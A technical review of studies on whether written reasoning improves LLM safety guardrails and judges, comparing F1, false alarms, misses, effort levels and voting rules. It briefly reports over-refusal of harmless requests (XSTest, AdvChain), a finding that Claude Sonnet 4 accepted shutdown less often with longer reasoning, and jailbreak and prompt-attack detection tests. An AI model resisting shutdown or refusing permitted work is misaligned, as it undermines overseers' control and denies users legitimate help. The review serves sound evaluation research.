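Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) ran a better-controlled comparison at NVIDIA in *Safety Through Reasoning*. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on the WildGuardMix dataset with labels alone and another with reasoning from the full-size DeepSeek-R1. They trained a third copy on one-sentence reasoning, and a fourth, "dual-mode" copy to reason on half the examples and answer directly on the rest. The table shows the F1 scores for each copy.

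| Test set | Labels only | Full reasoning | One sentence | Dual-mode, off | Dual-mode, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation (prompts) | 72.4 | 79.3 | 76.9 | 79.6 | 78.7 |
| XSTest (answers) | 87.9 | 93.8 | 92.3 | 92.5 | 94.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 (answers) | 81.2 | 77.0 | 80.5 | 81.2 | 75.7 |
| Average of the other six | 84.6 | 84.5 | 84.5 | 84.9 | 85.4 |
| Average of all nine | 83.2 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.7 | 84.6 |

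Sreedhar and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps most on "harder, adversarial benchmarks" such as OpenAI Moderation and XSTest. These two benchmarks account for the whole gain. On the other seven, average F1 was 84.1 without reasoning and 83.4 with it.

"Adversarial" may be the wrong word, since Liu and colleagues list both sets as containing no adversarial attacks. On JailbreakBench, which tests attempts to get around a model's safety training, F1 fell from 86.1 to 85.0 with reasoning. XSTest is instead difficult because it tests for exaggerated caution, using harmless questions that sound dangerous. A few sentences of reasoning about context could well help with those.

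The overall gain of 0.9 points is also less than twice the variation between training runs. When the researchers trained reasoning models on four random subsets of 5,000 examples, the average scores had a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

The full reasoning averaged about 300 tokens and the one-sentence version about 15, yet both copies of the guardrail scored 84.1 overall. Full reasoning increased the time per item by 171% over the label-only model, compared with 35% for one sentence. The short version also avoided most of the drop on Aegis answers. On standard safety tests, then, a guardrail seems to gain little from writing 14 or so more sentences.

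The dual-mode copy shows how much of the gain comes from training. With reasoning switched off, it scored 7.2 points higher than the label-only copy on OpenAI Moderation and 4.6 points higher on XSTest. Switching reasoning on barely changed its average score but lowered its score on Aegis answers by 5.5 points.

Written reasoning helped more when the rules were unfamiliar. Each scenario in the CoSA test set has its own policy, such as a game's rule allowing language most sites would ban. F1 on CoSA was 81.8 for the label-only copy, 83.7 with one sentence of reasoning and 88.2 with full reasoning. The dual-mode copy scored 83.2 with reasoning off and 86.5 with it on.

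Sreedhar and colleagues repeated the main experiments with a smaller model, Gemma-3-4B. Reasoning raised its safety average from 80.7 to 83.0, and a dual-mode copy scored 81.6 with reasoning off, so training alone explained less of the gain than it did with the larger model. Reasoning's advantage on custom policies nearly disappeared (83.1 without reasoning, 83.4 with it).

### Later guardrails with a reasoning switch

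NVIDIA has since released a guardrail whose operator can turn reasoning on or off. In *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) report that reasoning doesn't consistently improve the guardrail's F1, and that its average score on custom policies was the same in both modes. They recommend direct answers for speed and reasoning for audits.

In *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a guardrail at Capital One that can run with reasoning on, with it off, or in a third mode where the model decides for each rule whether to reason. Whenever the model chose to reason in the third mode during training, the researchers also sampled a verdict without reasoning. The model earned the largest reward when reasoning corrected a wrong verdict and the largest penalty when reasoning overturned a right one. F1 averaged 89.3 with reasoning off, 89.7 with it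 always on and 90.3 when the model chose. Each item took 11.6 seconds with reasoning always on and 2.6 seconds with it off.

Other researchers keep the training benefit without having the guardrail write out its reasoning. The guardrail in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) learns from written reasoning, then compresses it into hidden steps. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* takes a similar approach. In six of nine settings, its guardrail had a higher F1 on prompts than the written-reasoning model it was trained from.

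### LeanGuard and the GuardReasoner recipe

Na repeated the 1B comparison from *GuardReasoner* using the same training data and 13 public test sets, and trained each version three times. Both versions had the same base model, data and schedule, so the comparison is controlled. Llama-3.2-1B had an F1 of 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without it, a difference well within the variation between runs.

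Removing the reasoning helped more in T5, an older and smaller language model, where F1 rose from 72.97 to 80.02. Na treats this only as supporting evidence. T5 probably did better without reasoning because it learned from flawless reasoning but had to continue from its own imperfect text when tested.

The paper's best-known result compares LeanGuard, a classifier with 395 million parameters, with the GuardReasoner-1B model that Liu and colleagues released. LeanGuard reached an F1 of 82.90, and GuardReasoner-1B reached 82.05. LeanGuard processes the whole text at once and produces its labels in a single pass, using about a hundredth of the computation. But it also has a different architecture and newer pretraining, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Na claims only that a small classifier is good enough for these tests.

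The strict-threshold result has the same limitation. At a 1% false-alarm rate, LeanGuard's recall was 44.8% and the reasoning guardrail's was 10.1%. Reasoning probably explains part of this gap, because Chegini and colleagues found a similar gap when they switched reasoning on and off in a single trained guardrail.

Na extends the conclusion to 3B models but reports no label-only model of that size. The Llama copies in the controlled comparison were also trained for only one pass over the data, whereas Liu and colleagues used three passes and a second training stage. A model that has to learn hundreds of tokens of reasoning per example may need the extra training.

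### ResponseGuard on text and images

A second paper, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026), tests ResponseGuard, a label-only guardrail with 2 billion parameters that also reads images. The paper mainly compares it with GuardReasoner-VL, which has 3 billion parameters and reasons before answering. Both were trained on the same roughly 123,000 examples, but they have different base models and training objectives, so Na says the comparison isn't a controlled ablation.

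| F1 | ResponseGuard, labels only | GuardReasoner-VL, reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, text | 79.7 | 78.8 |
| Answers, with images | 71.6 | 71.2 |
| Answers, all | 77.3 | 76.6 |
| Prompts, text | 77.8 | 78.7 |
| Prompts, harmful-image set | 65.5 | 70.9 |
| Prompts, SPA-VL image set | 82.4 | 86.5 |
| Prompts, all | 75.9 | 78.7 |

The reasoning guardrail led on prompts, mostly because of the two image sets. Na suspects that poor perception of images limits both guardrails and that reasoning isn't the main cause of the gap. One piece of evidence is that the reasoning guardrail directs only about 6% of its attention to the image when it gives its verdict. This is weak evidence, because a model that has already described the image in its reasoning could use that description instead. Nobody has yet trained the same image guardrail with and without reasoning, so it's still unclear how much of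 the gap reasoning causes.

ResponseGuard takes 68 milliseconds per verdict, while its rival takes about 10 seconds, so it can check an answer after every sentence. Used this way, it stopped 95% of harmful answers before they finished, but also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. Each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm, even when the judge does no reasoning.

### Why the studies disagree

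The next table collects the comparisons in which the base model and the source data stayed the same.

| Study | Base model | F1, labels only | F1, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | 74.7 | 81.0 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | 72.7 | 81.9 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 83.3 |
| Wen and colleagues (label comes first) | Llama Guard 3 8B | 72.3 | 74.8 |
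| Sreedhar and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 83.2 | 84.1 |
| Sreedhar and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | 80.7 | 83.0 |
| Na | Llama-3.2-1B | 81.4 | 81.4 |
| Na | T5-base | 80.0 | 73.0 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the label-only scores, as the two Llama-3.2-1B rows show. With reasoning, Liu and colleagues got 81.0 and Na got 81.4, but their label-only scores differ by almost seven points. The large gains in *GuardReasoner* therefore seem to come mainly from a weak label-only baseline.

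The results also depend on the choice of tests. Sreedhar and colleagues weight nine test sets equally, so two of them can determine the result. Na averages results across three tasks, one of which is recognising refusals.

Wrong labels in the tests add more uncertainty. Liu and colleagues had three people recheck examples where GuardReasoner-8B disagreed with the official label. Correcting the labels raised the model's average F1 from 84.1 to 91.0. The corrected score overstates the model's performance, because the reviewers saw its explanations and rechecked only its apparent errors. Still, the corrections moved the score by about seven points, while the differences in the better-controlled Llama comparisons are less than one point. F1 on OpenAI Moderation, where Sreedhar and colleagues found their largest gain, had one of the biggest changes, rising from 72.0 to 83.4.

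When Na deliberately corrupted 30% of LeanGuard's training labels, its F1 fell only from 83.0 to 80.6. The experiment didn't include a reasoning guardrail trained on the same corrupted labels, so it can't show whether guardrails with or without reasoning are more robust to label errors.

Finally, base models differ from the start in how readily they flag content. *TRACE* (2026), which compares 18 guardrails, found that the ShieldGemma models and LlamaGuard-2 had much higher recall than precision, usually a sign of flagging too readily. Reasoning that clears harmless items would help such a guardrail more than one that is already lenient.

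### Signs of a shift towards leniency

None of the controlled comparisons reports precision and recall for both versions. But some test sets contain only harmful prompts, so a guardrail can't raise a false alarm on them and its recall can be calculated from its F1. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 such prompts. In the Llama experiment by Sreedhar and colleagues, the label-only copy caught all of them and the reasoning copy caught about 98. In Na's image study, the reasoning guardrail caught more than ResponseGuard, about 99 compared with 95. Both differences are only a few prompts.

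The shift appears larger for AdaGuard. With reasoning always on, its F1 fell from 92.9 to 89.6 on SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that models should refuse, but rose from 87.3 to 91.7 on XSTest. A guardrail that had become more lenient would show this pattern, because it would miss more harmful requests but clear more harmless ones that sound alarming. Llama-8B and Qwen-14B moved in the same direction when Chegini and colleagues turned reasoning on.

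One result hints that reasoning can also cause false alarms. *PSRT* (2025) replaced GuardReasoner-8B's reasoning with a ready-made "safe" reasoning text. On a set of harmless inputs, the share flagged appears to have fallen from 1.41% to 0.41%. But the "safe" text itself pushes the model towards a safe verdict, so this result doesn't show what the model would have done with no reasoning text.

ResponseGuard reports precision and recall only for the label-only model. On text, its precision was 81.7% and its recall 87.1%. On images, precision dropped to 67.7% and recall to 81.9%, so about a third of the image items it flagged were harmless. Without the same figures for the reasoning guardrail, we can't tell whether its higher F1 on image prompts came from fewer false alarms or fewer misses.

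### What this says about large models

In *GuardReasoner*, *ThinkGuard* and *Safety Through Reasoning*, the model that wrote the training explanations had already been given the correct label. The guardrails therefore learned to imitate arguments for a known answer, with little practice in noticing and correcting mistakes. This may explain Na's finding that regenerating a guardrail's reasoning rarely changes its verdict.

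Large reasoning models learn partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for correct answers regardless of how they reason. Sreedhar and colleagues tried this on their guardrail, but average F1 fell by 1.1 points. They noticed that models trained this way generally had lower recall for harmful material, another sign of leniency. AdaGuard's training included reinforcement learning, so the method can work for guardrails, at least with a more elaborate reward.

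The same papers contain a little evidence about large general models. Liu and colleagues found that asking GPT-4o to reason raised its average F1 from 73.7 to 78.6, while GPT-4 barely changed. However, when a model rejected a request, they counted that request as harmful or refused. GPT-4o rejected 37% of requests, so part of its gain could come from rejecting fewer of them.

*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) tested Gemini, Claude and GPT models on attacks hidden in prompts. Every model had a lower F1 with thinking on. But the Gemini and Claude models were limited to 1,024 thinking tokens, the GPT models ran at low reasoning effort, and the threshold stayed at 0.5. The result might be different for a large model with a much bigger budget.

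## Raising the amount of reasoning step by step

Turning reasoning on or off tests only the change from no reasoning to some. An operator choosing between low, medium and high effort needs a sweep, which means running the same judge on the same items at several levels and counting the false alarms and misses at each.

A search found no study that raises the amount of reasoning step by step in safety classification and reports false positives and false negatives separately. One may exist, but the available evidence comes mostly from judges of other things, such as mathematical proofs, and from tasks that involve no judging.

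### The gap in the safety evidence

OpenAI's guardrail gpt-oss-safeguard would be easy to test this way because users can run it at low, medium or high effort, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025). OpenAI compared the three levels on a general knowledge exam in 14 languages. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, the larger version's score in Arabic rises from 79.0 at low effort to 82.1 at high effort. OpenAI notes that the exam doesn't directly assess how the model classifies content under a policy.

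*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, comes closer to a step-by-step test. The firm ran gpt-oss-safeguard and other guardrails on 7,232 prompts and reported recall separately from specificity, the share of harmless material that a judge passes. It tested some guardrails with reasoning on and off but did not compare levels of reasoning effort.

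Chegini and colleagues argue that the threshold has to rise as reasoning gets longer, because the judge becomes more confident in its false alarms. That may be right, but they didn't vary the length of the reasoning. Their evidence is an example and the comparison between reasoning turned on and off. The reasoning budgets in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) apply to models deciding whether to refuse, which is a different task from judging.

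### Sweeps of proof graders and software judges

In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had language models score candidate proofs for olympiad problems, giving them each problem and a correct solution. A score of at least 6 out of 7 counted as a pass, and human experts had graded the same proofs. Failing a proof is equivalent to flagging it, so a false alarm is a sound proof that the judge fails, and a miss is a flawed proof that it passes.

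Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro graded 200 proofs at its default setting and again at high effort. Its reasoning was about four times as long at high effort, but its agreement with the human verdicts stayed at 0.840. Ten verdicts changed, five towards the human verdict and five away from it. The published agreement and F1 scores are enough to work out how often it wrongly accepted a proof and how often it wrongly rejected one.

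| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Default effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens per proof | about 2,400 | about 10,400 |
| Agreement with human verdicts | 0.840 | 0.840 |
| False alarms (of 57 sound proofs) | 3 | 6 |
| Misses (of 143 flawed proofs) | 29 | 26 |
| Cost of 200 verdicts | $7.07 | $28.61 |

So the judge became slightly more suspicious. Eight of the ten verdicts that changed went from pass to fail, and on balance it failed three more flawed proofs and three more sound ones. Agreement doesn't show this shift because the two changes cancel out. But ten changed verdicts are too few to conclude much, since ten tosses of a fair coin come out at least this lopsided about 11% of the time. Grayzel also ran Gemini only once per setting. When the three cheaper judges repeated the test with nothing changed, agreement varied by about two points from run to run for two of them.

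Reasoning effort mattered much more for gpt-oss-120b, the model from which OpenAI built the larger gpt-oss-safeguard. On another sample of 200 proofs, its agreement rose from 0.72 at minimal effort to 0.84 at the highest. Grayzel's counts imply that a judge that failed every proof in that sample would have scored about 0.69, only slightly below the model's score at minimal effort. The agreement figures don't show whether the model's errors at minimal effort were mostly false alarms or misses.

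The same model got worse with more effort on a different task. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Scalable Test Coverage Evaluation* (2025) covers judges that estimate how thorough a set of software tests is. The average error of gpt-oss-120b rose from 14.0 points at low effort to 15.3 at medium and 15.8 at high. The error of GPT-5 Nano, OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 model, rose from 9.7 to 17.0. GPT-5 Mini was most accurate at high effort, with an error of 7.2 points, but did better at low effort than at medium.

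More reasoning effort can help gpt-oss-120b on proofs and hurt it on software tests, so we can't infer much from either result about how it would judge harm. Results are also mixed for judges that watch computer-use agents. Higher effort made some overestimate how feasible tasks were in *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), and thinking helped frontier models little in *OSReward* (2026).

### Gains on hard items and losses on easy ones

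An average can also hide where the extra reasoning helps. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compares low and high effort in gpt-oss-20b on 160 questions about the best explanation of something. With high effort, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 86.3%, or six more correct answers. On the third of questions that people found hardest, it rose from 53.8% to 69.2%, or eight more correct answers, so the model must have got two more wrong on the rest.

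*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracks how answers change as the token budget grows. Most changes were from wrong to right at small budgets, but beyond about 7,000 tokens, changes from right to wrong became more common. The turning point came at 2,000 tokens for the easiest problems and 8,000 for the hardest. The researchers read 80 cases in which a right answer turned wrong, and in about two-thirds of them the model had explicitly reconsidered the correct answer and rejected it.

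If safety judges behave the same way, a large reasoning budget for every message would do the most damage on easy messages, which probably make up most of a guardrail's traffic. However, many guardrails stop reasoning before they reach either turning point. In NVIDIA's training experiment, for example, the full reasoning averaged about 300 tokens, well below the lower one.

Overthinking also seems to depend more on the model than on the question. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026), a bigger budget generally helped, but models sometimes lost a correct answer by overthinking. On 86% to 94% of the items where this happened, it happened to only one model. The eight models in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) often solved more tasks at higher effort but could still fail tasks they had solved at lower effort. An operator therefore can't assume that a judge set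 to high effort will get everything right that it gets right at low effort, or that the best setting for one judge will suit another.

### Inverse scaling and distraction

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which models do worse the longer they reason. They needed new tasks because longer reasoning did little harm on standard arithmetic tests.

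The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the "controlled" setup, the prompt asked for more or less thinking, with wording that ranged from "don't think" to "ultrathink", and set a token budget or an effort level. In the "natural" setup, they sampled five answers to each question without mentioning a budget, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy across the ranks. Each rank includes one answer to every question, so the longer answers don't come disproportionately from hard questions. But a model may write more because it started badly, so only the controlled setup can show that asking for more reasoning causes errors.

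The simplest task starts with a sentence such as "You have an apple and an orange" and ends by asking how many fruits you have. One to five distracting statements, for example about probabilities, come in between. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% as its reasoning got longer. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 70% to 30% in the natural setup with five distractors, though not in the controlled one. OpenAI's o3 was fairly stable. When the distractors were snippets of Python code, Opus 4 fell to about 80% in the controlled setup, while o3 improved with more reasoning.

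The reasoning text shows how the errors arose. Models brought up the irrelevant details early, considered the simple answer, then returned to the details, as if the answer had to use everything in the prompt.

Familiar wording caused a related problem. One question was worded like the birthday paradox, a well-known probability puzzle, but required only the number of rooms. The models recognised the puzzle and applied its complicated solution. In the controlled setup, o3 did better when extra distractors made the puzzle harder to recognise.

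Longer reasoning also led models to rely on plausible but weak clues. When Claude Opus 4 predicted students' grades from their habits with less reasoning, its predictions followed study hours, which had a 0.73 correlation with the real grades, but with more reasoning they followed sleep and stress more closely. Adding examples of real students and their grades to the prompt largely fixed this.

On logic puzzles, all three models that Gema and colleagues describe in detail did worse as their answers got longer in the natural setup, but the results were mixed in the controlled setup. In the longest answers, models tended to test one hypothesis after another and second-guess sound deductions.

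The researchers also asked models how they felt about being turned off. With more reasoning, the share of answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 but rose from 72% to 76% for o3. Most other results on safety-related questions were flat or noisy.

None of these tasks involves deciding whether something is harmful, so any lesson for safety judges is an inference. A judge that tries to use every detail might connect a question about bleach, a mention of an ex-husband and a complaint about work, and infer a threat that isn't there. It might also flag a harmless message because it resembles a known attack. But distraction could equally cause misses, since someone can hide a harmful request in a long, innocent story whose irrelevant details point towards "safe". The counting tasks can't show which error would be more common. The grades experiment suggests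 that a few labelled examples in the judge's policy might help.

The closest evidence that longer reasoning makes models invent things comes from factual questions. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), GPT-5-mini's hallucination rate rose by over 15% on one test as its reasoning grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. The rate rose by 25% for gpt-oss-20b but fell by 4.4% for Grok-3 mini. A model that makes up more facts when it reasons for longer might also make up more dangers, though recalling a fact from memory is rather different from judging a text in the prompt.

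### Why wrong verdicts have longer reasoning

An operator who reads a judge's logs may well find that its wrong verdicts come with longer reasoning, but this correlation alone doesn't show that the extra length caused the errors.

*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in legal reasoning. In one task, models had to decide whether a lawyer could emphasise or play down a difference between two cases. GPT-5 used 4,456 tokens on average when it was wrong and 3,081 when it was right. The researchers suggest that models overthink when they find a problem difficult. GPT-5 gave only about 20 wrong answers out of 253, so the average for wrong answers comes from a small sample, but other models showed similar gaps.

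Their other results suggest a simpler explanation, that hard cases cause both long reasoning and errors. GPT-5 averaged 487 tokens on the easiest of their three tasks and 7,025 on the hardest. Reasoning also seemed to help a lot. The thinking version of Qwen3-235B got 78.7% of the emphasise-or-play-down questions right, compared with 30.0% for the non-thinking version, although the two also differ in their training.

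A hypothetical guardrail shows how this can happen. It classifies 900 easy messages, using 300 tokens on each, and gets 98% right. It also classifies 100 hard messages, using 1,500 tokens on each, and gets 70% right. Its wrong verdicts average 1,050 tokens and its right ones 388. Yet if it would get only half of the hard messages right without reasoning, turning reasoning off would add 20 errors on them.

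*Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, reports a similar pattern in real models. Both sizes of gpt-oss did better at high effort than at medium, even though their wrong answers had longer reasoning than their right ones.

Models also reason at greater length about harder content moderation decisions. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, showed 1,854 people pairs of invented social media posts and asked which post was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs. Davidson made some pairs harder by using the same slur in both posts, or no slur in either, so that slurs couldn't distinguish the two. People took 31% longer on these pairs, and the models' reasoning was 51% to 306% longer.

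Because Davidson set the difficulty in advance, the experiment shows that hard cases cause longer reasoning. It can't show whether longer reasoning makes a judge more suspicious, since each answer was a forced choice between two posts. On the harder pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning summaries more often mentioned secondary details such as replies and like counts. That could be sensible attention to context or the kind of distraction that Gema and colleagues describe. We can't tell which, because there were no correct answers to check against.

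Davidson suggests using the length of reasoning to choose cases for human review. This may work better for types of content than for single posts. The correlation between people's response times and the models' reasoning length was at least 0.85 when Davidson averaged over combinations of slurs, but only 0.15 to 0.19 for individual decisions.

### Effort settings that don't take effect

A flat line in an effort sweep could mean that extra reasoning made no difference, or that the model did no extra reasoning. Won, Jang and Kim (2026) ran into this problem in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, when they gave models dilemmas about values and asked for a one-letter answer. At maximum effort, Claude Opus 4.8 reasoned on only 127 of 720 prompts (17.6%), while Claude Sonnet 5 reasoned on 83.1%.

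The language of the prompt made a large difference too. In a later session at the same setting, Opus 4.8 reasoned on 21% of the Korean prompts and 78% of the English ones. Its answers weren't safety verdicts, but they were very short, like those of a guardrail that returns only "safe" or "unsafe". A company's judge could therefore reason on most prompts in one language and few in another, with no change in settings.

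When a judge reasons on so few messages, the effect of reasoning is hard to detect in its overall results. If reasoning lowers the false-alarm rate by ten points on the messages where it occurs, but occurs on only 17.6% of messages, the overall rate falls by less than two points. A change that small could easily go unnoticed in a small test.

Even when a model reasons, it may reason very little. In *BiasTrace* (2026), gpt-oss-120b averaged 24 reasoning tokens at low effort and 86 at medium. The median at low effort was zero, so the model wrote no reasoning in at least half the cases. Comparing low and medium effort in this paper is therefore close to comparing no reasoning with some reasoning.

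Token budgets have the same weakness, because a budget is only a limit. The model in *TimeStampEval* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, typically used between 600 and 850 reasoning tokens, whether its budget was 1,000 or 20,000. The larger budgets made no noticeable difference to its accuracy. Grayzel's result for Gemini 3.1 Pro is more informative because the published token counts show that the model reasoned about four times as long.

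Small budgets can also distort a sweep by cutting the model off before it answers. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* separates these cases from overthinking, since both can look like a correct answer that went wrong. In a guardrail, a tight budget would look like suspicion if the system blocks messages that get no verdict, and like leniency if it lets them through.

### Asking several times and taking a vote

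With repeated sampling, the effect on suspicion depends heavily on the rule for combining the verdicts. If a judge flags an item with probability p each time, the chances that five samples lead to a flag are:

- at least one flag: 1 − (1 − p)⁵
- a majority of flags: 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵
- five flags: p⁵

| Chance that one sample flags the item | Flag if any of five does | Flag if a majority does | Flag only if all five do |
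|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 41% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 83% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 0.6 | 99% | 68% | 8% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | 99% | 59% |

If a judge flags a harmless item 30% of the time with one sample, a majority vote over five samples flags it only 16% of the time. Flagging the item if any of the five samples does raises that to 83%. With the same judge and the same compute, the rule for combining samples can therefore roughly halve the risk of a false alarm or nearly triple it.

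Majority voting makes the judge's more common verdict on an item even more common. If one sample flags a harmless item 60% of the time, a majority of five flags it 68% of the time. Voting can therefore increase false alarms as well as reduce them.

A judge's overall false-alarm rate isn't enough to predict how majority voting will change it. Suppose three judges each flag 30% of harmless items on a single run, and each is then run five times and decides by majority vote. The first always flags the same 30% of items, so voting leaves its rate at 30%. The second flags each item with probability 0.3, so voting lowers its rate to 16%. The third never flags one half of the items and flags each of the others with probability 0.6, so voting raises its rate to 34%. An operator can find out which of these a judge resembles by running it several times on the same harmless items.

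Trained guardrails may be most like the first judge, because fresh reasoning rarely changed the verdict in Na's test. Voting can't correct an error that the judge makes every time.

Grayzel compared these rules on real verdicts by running each cheap judge three more times on the same 200 proofs. A single run of gpt-oss-120b agreed with the human verdict 85.1% of the time on average, and a majority vote over the three new runs did no better, at 84.7%. Failing a proof if any of the three runs failed it raised agreement to 88.8%. The same rule raised agreement for Google's Gemma-4-31B from 81.0% to 84.9%. Both models tended to pass too many flawed proofs, so a stricter rule corrected their bias. The rule would probably lower agreement for a judge that already flags too many proofs.

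Grayzel also combined single verdicts from three different models on all 1,000 proofs in the benchmark, of which 341 were sound. Majority voting failed 30 sound proofs and passed 107 flawed ones. Failing a proof if any model failed it raised false alarms to 76 and cut misses to 45. Agreement with the benchmark's labels was similar, at 86.3% for the majority and 87.9% for the stricter rule, so an operator could choose between them mostly by which error would do more harm.

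More votes eventually stop helping. In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) had judges check whether answers followed each part of a user's instructions. They compared the resulting rankings with human ones using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. The next table shows the results for two judges that can run with or without thinking.

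| Correlation with human rankings | GLM-4.6 | Qwen-3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off, one sample | 0.284 | 0.253 |
| Thinking on, one sample | 0.422 | 0.285 |
| Thinking on, majority of three | 0.460 | 0.298 |
| Thinking on, majority of five | 0.484 | 0.296 |
| Thinking on, majority of nine | 0.480 | 0.294 |

Thinking helped both judges here, unlike in most of the moderation tests. Adding voting helped less than thinking had, and neither judge improved beyond five samples. Even with nine votes, Qwen-3-32B ranked answers less accurately than GLM-4.6 did with one.

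## What happens to a verdict while the judge reasons

Comparing final verdicts can show that reasoning changed them, but not how or when. Researchers who examine the reasoning itself have reached two conclusions that seem to conflict. In some plots, a judge's confidence that harmless messages are harmful rises steadily as it reasons. In other experiments, the verdict hardly changes, as if it were already fixed before the judge wrote anything.

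### Ways to watch a verdict form

One way to track the verdict is to interrupt the judge's reasoning. Chegini and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each token, added the text that introduces the label, and read the probability of "Unsafe" as the next word. This gives a curve of the judge's score from the start of its reasoning to the end.

Resampling means running the judge again on the same item so that it writes different reasoning, then counting how often the verdict changes. If a verdict depends on which arguments the judge happens to write, it should vary from run to run.

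A probe is a small classifier that predicts an answer from a model's internal activity, the numbers the model computes while processing each token. Researchers train the probe at points where they know the answer and then apply it earlier in the reasoning. If the probe already predicts the final verdict there, the model may have decided by that point.

### From 9% to 99%

The example that went from 9% to 99% was a harmless ToxicChat message judged by Llama-8B, which had no special training as a guardrail. The model would have passed the message if it had answered at once, so in this case the reasoning does seem to have produced the false alarm.

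To find out whether this was typical, the researchers averaged the curves of many false alarms in four settings: Llama-8B on harm, Qwen-7B on harm, their trained guardrail, and Llama-8B on unsupported answers. In all four, the average climbed throughout the reasoning and ended close to certainty.

These averages don't show that reasoning raises suspicion of harmless items in general. The researchers included an item only if the judge ended up flagging it, so every curve had to finish above 0.5, wherever it began. Curves chosen because they finish high tend to rise, even if reasoning makes the judge less suspicious overall.

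In an invented example, a judge scores 1,000 harmless messages. Before reasoning, it gives 300 of them a score of 0.6 and the other 700 a score of 0.1. After reasoning, 100 messages from the first group and 20 from the second score 0.99, and all the rest score 0.01. Reasoning has cut the false alarms from 300 to 120 and roughly halved the average score, from 0.25 to 0.13. But a plot of only the 120 final false alarms would show their average score rising from 0.52 to 0.99.

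Llama-8B's real counts look rather like this. Reasoning reduced its false alarms from 1,095 to 453, and the model had also flagged 390 of those 453 without reasoning. It flagged the other 63, about one in seven, only when it reasoned. A message that starts at 9% is therefore probably an unusual false alarm for this model. The two modes used different prompts, though, so the start of a curve isn't exactly the score without reasoning.

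Averaging over misses would probably show the opposite pattern, with curves falling as the judge reasons toward "Safe". That plot would describe more of Llama-8B's behavior, since reasoning mostly made it more lenient.

*AdvChain* (2025) has a similar problem in its analysis of models that refuse harmless requests. GPT-4o scored each step of their reasoning for helpfulness, from 1 to 5, and the score often dropped below 2 in the second half. But the analysis included only cases that started at 4 or more and ended in refusal, so the scores had to fall.

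### Why scores go to the extremes

Polarisation doesn't depend on this kind of selection, because it appears in the scores of all items. With reasoning off, many of the trained guardrail's scores were between 0.3 and 0.7, and its wrong verdicts had lower confidence. With reasoning on, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, whether the verdict was right or wrong. QwQ-32B's scores also moved further towards both ends, for both harmless and harmful items. Na found an extreme case in GuardReasoner-VL, the guardrail for text and images, where 99.8% of scores were at 0 or 1.

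Part of the explanation may be when researchers read the score. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) makes this argument about judges that write their reasoning and then choose one of four verdicts. By the time such a judge reaches the label, its reasoning has already stated a verdict, and the label only repeats it. If the reasoning ends with "this request is harmful", a 99% probability of "Unsafe" mostly measures how likely the label is to match that sentence, and is little guide to how close the judge came to the opposite conclusion.

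If this is right, reasoning hides a judge's uncertainty more than it removes it, and averaging the scores from several chains could recover some of that uncertainty. If six chains out of ten end in "Unsafe", each chain scores about 0.99 or 0.01, but the average is close to 0.6.

### Evidence that the verdict comes first

Na compared LeanGuard and ResponseGuard with reasoning guardrails. In the text study, regenerating these guardrails' reasoning changed the majority verdict on 5.08% of inputs. In the image study, Na drew five reasoning chains per item from GuardReasoner-VL. Two chains for the same item led to different verdicts in 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases.

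Na also trained a probe on the text guardrail's internal state just before the verdict, then applied it to an early, a middle and a late token of the reasoning. The probe's average confidence in "harmful" was about 0.67 at both the early token and the verdict. In the image study, reasoning length had almost no correlation with correctness (−0.03).

Na concludes that the guardrail decides first and that its reasoning only justifies the decision. The results are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it.

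A stable verdict can still depend on reasoning. A model that works out 17 × 24 step by step may get 408 every time when resampled, but fail without the working. Na's argument is about how often reasoning overturns the verdict the guardrail would give from the input alone. Resampling doesn't measure this, because it compares verdicts that all came after reasoning. Switching reasoning off is a closer test, and it changed at least a tenth of the verdicts of Llama-8B and Qwen-14B, though neither was a trained guardrail.

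Unstable verdicts on 5% of inputs may also account for a large share of a guardrail's errors. If the guardrail gets 20% of its verdicts wrong and all the unstable verdicts are among them, a quarter of its errors depend on which reasoning chain it generates.

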